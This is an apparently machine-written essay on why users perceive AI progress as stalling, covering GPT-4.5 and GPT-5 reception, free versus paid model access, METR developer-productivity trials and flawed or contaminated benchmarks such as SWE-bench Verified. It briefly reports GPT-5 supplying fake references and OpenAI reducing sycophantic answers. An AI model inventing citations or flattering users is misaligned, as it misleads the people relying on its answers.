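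One explanation he offered was that he had "high taste". On this account, voters who shared that taste noticed what was new in GPT-4.5, but voters without it outnumbered them. TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) quotes a blunter reply: "The voters have poor taste."

That explanation requires more than voters who failed to notice a difference. Suppose a fifth of them had taste and chose GPT-4.5 90% of the time, while the rest guessed. GPT-4.5 would have won with 58% of the vote. For its share to fall to 35%, as it did on the third prompt, the other voters would have had to choose GPT-4 nearly four times out of five, so they must have noticed a difference and preferred GPT-4's joke. Perhaps they shared a bias towards safe, familiar jokes, much as the crowd workers of 2023 favoured confident answers, or perhaps GPT-4's joke was funnier.

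Zvi's own votes fit poorly with the taste explanation. He believed that GPT-4.5 had better taste than other models and complained that "people have no taste". But when he compared the answers without trying to work out which model had written them, he agreed with the public on four of the five prompts and preferred GPT-4's answer on three. In those three cases, he thought both answers were bad and picked the one that was "modestly less awful". He also asked Claude to judge the pairs, and its choices looked random.

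A commenter on Zvi's *On GPT-4.5* thought that people arguing over the pairs of answers had overlooked how similar they were. He said both models had written unfunny stand-up routines and childish or unmetrical verse, and that their answers were bad in the same way. When GPT-4 came out, he had quickly found puzzles that it solved and GPT-3.5 didn't, and nobody had needed taste to see the difference. He saw the talk of taste as an accidental admission of defeat. Another commenter disagreed, saying that a closer look at examples posted by the writer Gwern had changed his mind in GPT-4.5's favour.

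If both answers are poor, the models have not reached the task's ceiling, and the voters would probably have recognised a funnier routine or a better poem. The simplest reading of the results on these five prompts is that GPT-4.5 had not improved much.

### Testing an appeal to taste

Zvi recognised the danger of defining taste as whatever people with taste prefer. If a preference for GPT-4.5 is the only sign that a voter has taste, no poll could disprove the claim that voters with taste prefer GPT-4.5, whatever it writes. Supporters of GPT-4 could make the same argument, and neither group could show that the other was wrong.

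An independent test would have to select discerning judges, such as working comedy writers and poetry editors, before they saw any answers. The judges would compare the models blind on a few hundred prompts, with several answers from each model, because a single good joke may be luck. If taste explains Karpathy's result, they should favour GPT-4.5 more than the public does and agree with one another more often than chance. If they agree no more often than randomly chosen people do, they have individual preferences, but there is little sign of a shared standard that the public fails to meet.

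Studies of this kind can succeed. Professional translators found faults that crowd workers had missed, and they qualified through their training, as did the expert readers in the 2025 fiction study. OpenAI's 56.8% win rate on creative requests does not show whether skilled writers noticed more than other testers, because OpenAI did not separate the two groups.

In April 2026, Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as more tasteful. *AI's taste test* (Axios, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying this meant answers closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". Researchers can test that claim by asking experienced practitioners to judge the model's answers.

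### GPT-5's first days

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after people had waited more than two years for it. ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, and users could no longer select the older models. The automatic switch broke on the first day, and Altman said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Many early testers were therefore judging the quick model's answers to questions that should have gone to the reasoning model, so even those who described the answers accurately could have misjudged GPT-5's abilities.

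The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport published the best-known plateau verdict in The New Yorker a week later. His summary on his own site, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, said GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine", slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. He asked whether the AI then in use might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had predicted such an outcome for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Marcus had also dismissed GPT-4.5 as "mostly a nothing burger" on the afternoon of its release, though Zvi thought that was too early for an informed opinion.

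Newport argued that the big advances of GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from training larger models on more text. When that brought smaller returns, he said, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one, and expected gradual improvements rather than more large leaps. GPT-4.5 fits his claim about smaller returns well, since OpenAI used about ten times GPT-4's training compute and the model still scored below o3-mini in mathematics. His expectation of gradual improvement is a forecast that depends on how far post-training can go.

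An exchange under Newport's post shows how an expert can test a new model and remain dissatisfied. A researcher in a very specialised field complained that ChatGPT was terrible at almost everything in that field, and another reader suggested GPT-5's reasoning mode. The researcher tried it on a real problem from work and reported that the answer was possibly better than the older model's would have been, but still confidently wrong. GPT-5 then supplied references that the researcher recognised as fake, because they cited the person who had posed the problem. The same researcher edits a journal and had found that AI-written submissions were obvious rubbish within the editor's own speciality but often looked good outside it.

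### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many ordinary users were angry for a different reason. VentureBeat reported that within hours, forums filled with complaints that GPT-5 was cold, robotic and less creative than GPT-4o. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it as an option about a day after withdrawing it.

These users noticed the difference between the two models immediately and disliked it. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering and less effusive, cutting the share of sycophantic answers from 14.5% to under 6%. A person who used ChatGPT for company could reasonably miss the old manner even if GPT-5 was far better at mathematics. Another user wrote on Reddit that GPT-5 was probably better for research and programming but that GPT-4o had been much better for developing stories and characters. These users were complaining about losing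 something useful, as users had when GPT-4's behaviour changed in 2023.

Some of the anger also came from losing the choice of model. One user cancelled a subscription because they had used the older models for separate purposes. Another mourned GPT-4.5, which reviewers had found unimpressive in February. The user wrote that it "genuinely talked to me" and had been "my only friend". People who valued a warm manner had evidently noticed the warmth that OpenAI claimed for GPT-4.5.

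### The blind vote between GPT-4o and GPT-5

An anonymous developer, @flowersslop, built a website for blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the answer they preferred from two in each round, and then learned which model they had favoured. The site used the non-reasoning chat version of GPT-5 and told both models to give short, unformatted answers so that visitors could not recognise them by layout.

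VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share preferred GPT-4o. It counted more than 213,000 views but published no tally of votes. People may have been more likely to post results that surprised them, which would inflate GPT-5's share if many had demanded GPT-4o's return and then chose GPT-5. But fans of GPT-4o might have been just as eager to post results that vindicated them.

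VentureBeat took the split as a sign that people want different things from a chatbot, which may be true, but the results would look much the same if everyone had identical preferences. If every visitor preferred GPT-5's answer 55% of the time and played ten rounds, chance alone would leave about half of them with a result favouring GPT-5, about a quarter with one favouring GPT-4o, and the rest with a tie. To find out whether there are really two groups, the developer would need to retest the same people and see whether they favoured the same model again.

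The instructions for short, plain answers also removed some of what people had been arguing about. They suppressed the expansive style that GPT-4o's fans liked, and the site turned off the reasoning that gave GPT-5 its largest advantages. The test therefore compared brief everyday answers, and a slight preference for GPT-5 on those is roughly what one would expect if chat was close to saturated, as Altman said that month.

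Even with reasoning turned on, the gap was not always visible. The two models were almost level on Arena's hard prompts that October. Raters may have been unable to tell which answers were better, or they may have liked GPT-4o's manner, but rising standards could not explain the near-tie.

### How far GPT-5 was from earlier models

Whether GPT-5 was a big improvement depends on the model one compares it with. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using a formula related to the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. The METR figures below come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026):

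| Model | Released | Epoch index | METR task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 121 minutes |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |

GPT-5 was only 2 points above o3-pro on the index but 21.2 points above GPT-4o. A subscriber who switched from o3-pro therefore gained about a tenth as much as someone who switched from GPT-4o, provided that the second person used GPT-5's reasoning mode. Most ChatGPT users had not tried any reasoning model before GPT-5, so they had missed most of the improvement since GPT-4. GPT-4o, the model they knew, was only 3 points better than GPT-4.

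GPT-5 scored 2 points higher than o3-pro and came out about two months later, a rate of about 12 or 13 points a year. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, so GPT-5 was at most slightly below the trend. The task length measured by METR also rose quickly, by 77% in the not quite four months between o3 and GPT-5, which is equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. At that rate, a model released two years after o3 could handle tasks about 40 times as long.

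OpenAI had released GPT-5's improvements in stages. If it had kept its reasoning models secret and gone straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the test scores would have jumped by 21 points in a day. A commenter had made a similar point about GPT-4.5, arguing that people could easily see the difference between models when only a few were well known, but that by 2025 there were so many intermediate models that each new one looked like a small change. People were comparing the step to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the name "GPT-5" encouraged the comparison.

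Different explanations therefore fit different groups. Reviewers who already used o3 were right to see GPT-5 as a small step, though they may have mistaken a few months' progress for that of two and a half years. People who tried GPT-5 while the automatic switch was broken often did not get the better model. Those who wanted GPT-4o back missed its conversational style. Unseen gains best explain the reaction of people who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and found their everyday answers about as good as before. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4o on benchmarks, but the blind votes suggest that these users had little improvement to see.

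METR's tasks come largely from software and similar technical work, and a model that completes half of the tasks that take people 214 minutes still fails the other half. In March 2026 METR corrected a problem in its method, and the correction lowered recent models' task lengths by up to 20%. Even if it lowered GPT-5's figure by the full 20% and left o3's unchanged, GPT-5 would still be about 40% ahead.

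### What became of the August 2025 verdicts

In September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 on Epoch's index, a rise of 17 points. The 24-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had taken 29 months. If "for a while" meant at least a year, and "as good as it's going to be" referred to measured capability, the answer to Newport's question was no. Progress on the index was faster after his article than the average between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

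METR's measurements also kept rising until they reached the limit of its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times GPT-5's figure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so these data don't give a more exact ratio.

Part of Newport's argument survives these figures. He said that post-training raised benchmark scores on particular tasks without bringing the large leaps in practical usefulness that people had come to expect, and Marcus told him that companies were not finding the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. An index made from benchmark scores cannot refute that, because it would rise whether or not the models became much more useful in practice. It does refute the simpler conclusion many readers took from the headline,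 that the models themselves would stop getting better.

Newport's account of the cause has also held up better than his forecast. GPT-4.5 showed that OpenAI was getting disappointing returns from simply enlarging its models. Newport inferred that overall progress would slow, but refining the models improved them more than his comparison with car tuning suggested. Most of the 19 points between GPT-4o and o3-pro in the table above had come from the methods that he expected to bring only gradual improvement. That was a reason to doubt his inference, although it would have seemed reasonable to someone who read only the reviews of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025.

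Marcus was still sceptical in September 2026, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). This claim differs from his verdict on GPT-5. A model can be much better than the one released a year earlier and still fall short of general intelligence, so the 17 points are not evidence against his claim about Astra.

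## Which users meet the better models, and what they notice

People can't notice an improvement in a model they have never used, even if their requests are hard enough to benefit from it and they know enough to recognise a better answer. They may therefore perceive a plateau without being at a task ceiling or a judge ceiling. Giving them the better model would show whether lack of access was the reason, because only those who are not at a ceiling should notice a difference.

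On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch of GPT-5, Altman said that the share of ChatGPT users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. According to Dataconomy (2025), he cited the increase as a reason to raise the limits on reasoning. Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had used the old model menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. In Fast Company's (2025) view, the figures explained why GPT-5's reception fell so far short of OpenAI's expectations.

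These are daily shares, so they don't measure how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. At most 30% of free users could have tried one in a month, and only if a different 1% did so each day. Among Plus subscribers, the 7% daily share could come from a small group using one every day or from nearly everyone using one occasionally.

The share of users who used reasoning after the launch explains GPT-5's reception better than the share before it. People new to reasoning models had the most to gain from GPT-5, but even in its first days, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers did not use its reasoning on a given day. Most people were therefore judging the new model without its main improvement.

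### What free and paying users get

After OpenAI repaired GPT-5's automatic switch, it sent some free users' questions to a reasoning model without their asking. What happened to the switch later is therefore a rough test of whether access was the only obstacle. In December 2025 OpenAI removed it for free accounts and the cheap Go plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Pplware's *OpenAI predefine o modelo mais barato para utilizadores gratuitos no ChatGPT*, which summarises a report by WIRED, gives the cost of reasoning as one motive. It also cites people close to the process, who said the switch had hurt ChatGPT's daily-use figures because many users disliked the wait. A reasoning model could take several minutes, and OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cut the thinking short, according to The Decoder.

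If the slower answers had struck these users as much better, more of them would presumably have waited. Many people therefore seem to have used the better model and noticed mainly the delay, as one would expect if they could no longer see improvement. Or they may have seen that the answer was better but decided that a recipe wasn't worth a three-minute wait. OpenAI published no figures to distinguish these reactions.

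The free and paid versions of ChatGPT have differed ever since:

| Date | Free plan | Plus plan |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant, with one reasoning query a day | Up to 3,000 reasoning queries a week |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, with adjustable reasoning |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

Luna is the smaller and cheaper model in each pair. In August, free users also got a "Think" button, which made Luna reason for longer but did not switch them to Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* said that many people miss the gap in quality because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". OpenAI objected to an earlier version of the article, pointing out that Luna was still better than the previous free model.

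In OpenAI's own tests, the gap between the free and paid models depends on the task. On questions about finance, medicine and law, the share of answers with a factual error was 62% lower for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, and 68% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid one, than for GPT-5.5 Instant, so free users got most of the improvement. On a web-search test, however, the paid model beat the free one by about a dozen points in each generation, while the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 added only 1.5 to 2.4 points, according to Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous*. By that test, a free user would have gained five to eight times as much from subscribing as from waiting for the next generation. If most of that user's requests resemble web searches, each update will look minor even though a much better model is available by subscription.

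OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to get. OKDiario's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026) quotes release notes from October that list Astra, which set September's record benchmark scores, only under the "Pro" reasoning option. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* gives OpenAI's count of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and most of them will have read about Astra without trying it.

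Some users get an old model through a feature that looks new. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker model from the GPT-4o era, although people might expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. When he asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Someone who found voice mode no better that spring than two years earlier would have been right about voice mode.

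The largest recent gains have been in coding agents, which few people use. OpenAI's agent Codex had roughly 8 million weekly users by mid-July 2026, more than a million of whom used it for work other than software, according to The Next Web (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reported that OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in all that month, so fewer than 1% of them used Codex. Both counts come from OpenAI, and some of the rest may have used a rival agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

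### Shumer, Karpathy and the two groups of users

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer told friends and family outside the industry that most people were judging AI by the wrong product. He wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) that the free version was "over a year behind" the paid one, and compared it to a flip phone in the age of smartphones. He warned that even paying users often get a weaker model by default, and urged readers to select the best model and give it real work, such as a whole contract, instead of quick questions. He thought people who were unimpressed by ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 were right at the time, but declared that the debate about AI "hitting a wall" was over.

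Shumer's remark about the free version is only partly fair. Since December, free users had been on GPT-5.2 Instant, part of OpenAI's newest series, so the model wasn't a year old. His claim makes more sense if he meant ability, because reasoning models had existed for over a year and free users still had very little access to them.

According to Shumer, anyone who still thought AI had stalled had not used the current models, was relying on an experience from 2024, or had an incentive to play down the progress. These explanations leave out people who use the best model every day for work on which it has not improved. They also leave out the researcher who, with an open mind, tried a current model, GPT-5 in reasoning mode, on a specialised problem and received fake references.

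Shumer's evidence also drew objections. He described giving an AI the idea for an app, leaving for four hours and returning to finished work that was "usually perfect". Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, complained that nearly all of Shumer's evidence was personal experience of this kind. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* accepted some of his facts but not his large conclusions, and noted that he runs a company selling an AI writing assistant. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also called *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed but called most of the rest irresponsible. The critics mainly disputed what the progress would do to jobs and society, and at least the last two replies accepted that the models could do such work.

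Karpathy gave a more careful version of the argument in April. He described one group who had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed their opinion from its silly mistakes, and another who paid for the latest agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. He wrote that the two groups were talking past each other because both were describing something real. Voice mode could get a very simple question wrong while Codex spent an hour successfully reorganising a large program.

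Karpathy thought that some casual users lacked access to the better models, but unlike Shumer, he did not think a subscription would close the gap. In his view, even people paying $200 a month would see less progress in search, writing and advice than in technical work. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* emphasises one of his reasons, that developers can train a model most efficiently where software can check its answers automatically. Karpathy also thought that companies put more effort into programming because business customers pay well for it.

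Programmers are also unusually well placed to notice progress, because they can often check a model's work by running the code. This ease of checking also makes programming easier to train. If models had improved equally at programming and legal advice, programmers would still have been the first to say so. Their greater enthusiasm is evidence that models have improved more at programming, but part of it may come from how easily they can check the results.

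Karpathy did not survey either group. METR (2026) came closest, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it, depending on how the question was worded. People who used AI more, or who had more experience with it, reported larger gains, as did users of Claude Code and Codex.

This pattern fits with heavy users seeing gains that light users miss, but it could also arise because people whose work suits AI use it more. Everyone in the survey did technical work, so its light users were not casual users in Karpathy's sense. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen.

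OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that after six months, ordinary users send 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work. If the same people do broaden their requests this way, some will move past their task ceiling without any new release. But people who found little use for ChatGPT may have quit before six months, which would raise the averages even if nobody's habits had changed.

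### Willison's two days with Claude Opus 4.5

Users who try a better model on demanding work do not always notice an improvement. Anthropic gave Simon Willison early access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a weekend in November 2025, and he used it to restructure large parts of his program sqlite-utils. The model did most of the work across 20 sets of changes, which added 2,022 lines of code and deleted 1,173. When his access expired on Sunday evening, he still had a few issues to fix. He switched back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace", as he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025).

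He still thought Opus 4.5 was an excellent model, but he could not say that his weekend's work could have revealed a meaningful difference between the two. He mostly blamed himself. He used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond the best models, but they had solved one after another and he had not replaced them. He also wished that companies would publish prompts on which the old model failed and the new one succeeded, which would mean more to him than a few extra points on a benchmark.

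Willison has followed language models closely for years and could read and run the code, so any ceiling he hit probably came from the tasks. The comparison was also weaker than it sounds, because Sonnet got only the last few issues, after Opus had done much of the restructuring, and Willison's own reading and deciding may have determined how fast the work went with both models. Even on identical work, a model that completed 95% of such changes correctly would fail about once in 20, compared with about twice for a model that completed 90%.

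Willison's view soon changed. Before the end of the year he used Codex with GPT-5.2 to translate a Python program for reading web pages into JavaScript in four and a half hours, and it went better than he expected. On 4 January 2026 he wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where small improvements had crossed "an invisible capability line" and made it possible to solve many harder programming problems. In May he said at a Python conference that coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work" in November, and that it had taken "a little while for this to become clear" (Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*).

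A small calculation shows how an improvement could be invisible in one kind of work and dramatic in another. Suppose an older agent gets each step of a job right 98% of the time and a newer one 99.5%, and any mistake that nobody corrects ruins the job. The chance of success then depends on how many steps the agent takes before someone looks:

| Steps before a person checks | Older agent | Newer agent |
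|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |

A programmer who checks every five steps would correct the occasional slip and work at nearly the same pace with either agent. One who leaves for an hour would find that the weaker agent usually fails and the stronger one usually succeeds. Willison may have supervised his sqlite-utils work closely because other people depend on that program. The translation project was easier to hand over because a large public test suite could check the result.

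Over the Christmas holidays he and many other programmers tried to find out how much the agents could do. One of his projects was a version of JavaScript written in Python, which he later called "buggy, slow, insecure" and unnecessary. It was still a harder test of the agents than his weekend of restructuring, because he was asking for things he wouldn't have asked of an earlier model. In the image-generation experiment by Jahani and colleagues, people also had to change their requests before they saw the full benefit of a better model.

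The delay shows that an experienced user with early access can miss an improvement he later considers important. His November report accurately described his weekend, but if his later view is right, anyone who concluded from it that AI had plateaued at programming was misled.

That later view may partly reflect hindsight. Willison did not have GPT-5.2 during his weekend with Opus. In January he named it as one of the two models behind the November change, but in his May talk he did not list it among November's leading models. By May the best models had changed again, as had the tools around them and Willison's skill in using them, so he may have credited November with some of what came later.

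Other programmers also disagreed about the date. In February, Paul Ford, a writer and former head of a software company, dated the sudden improvement to November, while Karpathy dated it to "specifically this last December". The programmer Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, wrote that month that "Opus 4.5 (and the models that came after it)" were far better than models released only months before. Because he grouped Opus 4.5 with later models, it is unclear from his remark how much of the change came with Opus 4.5.

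But hindsight from May can't explain the whole reversal. Willison was already calling it an inflection point on 4 January, about six weeks after his first report and before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. To find out how much Opus 4.5 itself had contributed, he would have needed to give his holiday projects to Sonnet 4.5 as well.

### Alderson's leap that the tests did not show

In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, the software developer Martin Alderson believed that he was living through an advance as important as GPT-4 and that the standard benchmarks did not show it.

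Like Willison, he at first noticed "absolutely no difference" between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. After using Opus for a while, he realised that he had stopped constantly interrupting it. It could work for an hour or more without going badly wrong, for example while building dashboards from a large and complicated database, and he guessed that it could run about five times as long as before. In the invented example above, the newer agent makes a mistake every 200 steps on average and the older one every 50, so an improvement of 1.5 percentage points in the success rate per step can produce a difference of roughly that size.

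Alderson argued that benchmarks run a model alone and mark the result pass or fail, while he plans with the agent, watches it and steps in when it strays. A test that records only the final result would not show how often he had to step in. This is a good objection to many benchmarks, though METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete come close to what he noticed.

Alderson's other example was web design. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced pages that looked far better to him than the plain, emoji-filled ones he got from other models, and he knew of no benchmark for design taste. He wrote that he was judging with "non-professional-designer eyes". Professional designers might have seen a smaller improvement, or decided that the model had learned one fashionable style. He suggested having a panel of designers rank the results.

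As a developer, Alderson was thrilled by the new coding agents, but he agreed with the people who saw a plateau in ordinary chat. He thought that chatting was mostly no longer a useful way to compare models, and that most people now found each release a bit disappointing. For everyday questions he had gone back from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the older Sonnet 3.5 because it answered faster, although he thought Gemini was probably better. The free users who did not want to wait for GPT-5 to reason made the same choice.

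Alderson's report could mean that the benchmarks understated the progress, or that he overstated it. He gives no count of his interruptions before and after the change. An experiment with other developers is one reason such a count would be useful.

### How well developers judged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They worked on large, established open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

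Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, so nobody could save the easy tasks for the AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming in the first half of 2025.

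Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had recorded themselves for each task, so the developers' own records contradicted their overall impression. They could make this mistake even with accurate times, because each developer did a task only once, either with AI or without, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said the study did not fully explain why the gap arose.

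Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where experts worked on large programs with strict standards, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general or that later models would.

The trial also compared AI with no AI, rather than a new model with an old one. If a developer always overestimates AI's benefit by 40 points, the error cancels when she compares two models, and she may judge the improvement correctly. The trial does not show whether the error is constant. Excitement about a new release could easily increase it.

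METR began a second trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This time 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
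| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI appears to have gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, but both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR considers its new data unreliable, mainly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

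If those developers were right about the tasks they held back, the trial missed the largest gains and its estimates are too low. METR thinks this is likely, and believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But the first trial gave reason to doubt developers' expectations of AI, so their reluctance to work without it doesn't show how large the gains were. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted in March 2026, gives a speedup of about 6% overall, and between 5% and 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

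METR's survey of early 2026 found more signs of overstatement. The median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, around the time the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The people and projects were different, so both could be true. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

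A person can also be right about speed and still overrate the benefit. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display much faster than usual, although the project hardly needed one. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Their estimates may have been more accurate because they knew about the first trial, or they may have corrected too far.

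For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR later examined internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews from some of AI's heaviest users. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment supports the enthusiasts' belief that AI had become a real help in technical work by late 2026, but it doesn't show that individual developers can judge how much it helps.

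Impressions therefore err in both directions. Willison probably underrated Opus 4.5 after two days of heavy use, while the developers in METR's first trial thought their tools were saving them time when the tools were slowing them down. All of them were experienced programmers assessing their own work, so they were about as well placed as any user to judge AI.

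## The case that the users are right

The claim that users are missing real progress depends on test scores, and in 2026 OpenAI gave up on one of the best-known tests.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Lovely's most dramatic figure, a rise from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of 500 software bugs. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

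Remembering the published repairs inflates a model's score, while bad tests lower it by rejecting correct repairs. The flawed problems in the audit number about 82, or 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who fixed every bug correctly could score as low as 84%. The South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in May 2026 that leading models' scores on this benchmark had risen from the 30s to the 80s since August 2024. Near 84%, bad tests would flatten the scores even if the models were still improving, and any higher score would partly reflect luck or memory. Recent scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore poor evidence of either progress or a plateau.

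Lovely's figure is older and lower. To see how much of it memory could explain, suppose a model remembers the repairs for a share c of the problems and solves a share t of the others by its own work. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × t.

If a model that scored 72% had memorized a fifth of the repairs, it solved 65% of the remaining problems. If it had memorized half, it solved 44% of the rest, still ten times the earlier system's 4.4%. To be no better than the earlier system, it would have to have memorized 71% of the repairs while the earlier system had memorized none. The audit showed only that models had seen some of the problems.

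Scores can also rise because of "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Lovely himself wrote that much of the progress came from scaffolding. The rise from 4.4% to 72% was in the scores of whole systems, so a person typing into a chat window got only part of the improvement.

The same problem affects newer tests. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that o3 made famous, can run with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) or with one adapted to the provider's own features. ARC Prize's results for the two models that OpenAI released in November 2026 were:

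| Model | Provider's harness | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.2% | 54.9% |

The models look almost equal with one harness and are 15 points apart with the other, so a headline that gives only one of these figures omits information a customer would want.

GPT-5 had already given people reason to doubt SWE-bench in particular. Tangermann reports in *GPT-5 Users Say It Seriously Sucks* that when OpenAI published the model's system card, Eli Lifland first observed that it showed no improvement on any coding test except SWE-bench. A general improvement in programming should appear on several tests. But METR's measure of task length did rise with GPT-5, so Lifland's point weakens OpenAI's evidence more than it weakens the case for progress.

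Other gains don't depend on SWE-bench. In December 2024, o3 solved 75.7% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles at about $26 each. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 98.5% at 17 cents each, roughly a 150th of the cost. ARC Prize, which does not sell models, tested both. In mathematics, two users claimed in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of Epoch's open problems. The problem's author had not yet confirmed the solution when thezvi reported the claim in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. Memorization cannot explain a solution to a problem that nobody had solved before. The Lean proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are better evidence of the same kind, because a computer has checked them.

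This reply supports the claim that measured capability rose, but its evidence comes from puzzles and research mathematics. An accountant could accept all of it and still doubt that the models had improved at accounting. Kyunghyang Shinmun cites research by the Oxford Internet Institute and others that found only 16% of 445 benchmarks used methods backed by checks such as statistical testing. Many benchmarks therefore give her little reason to change her mind.

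### The paper that TIME removed

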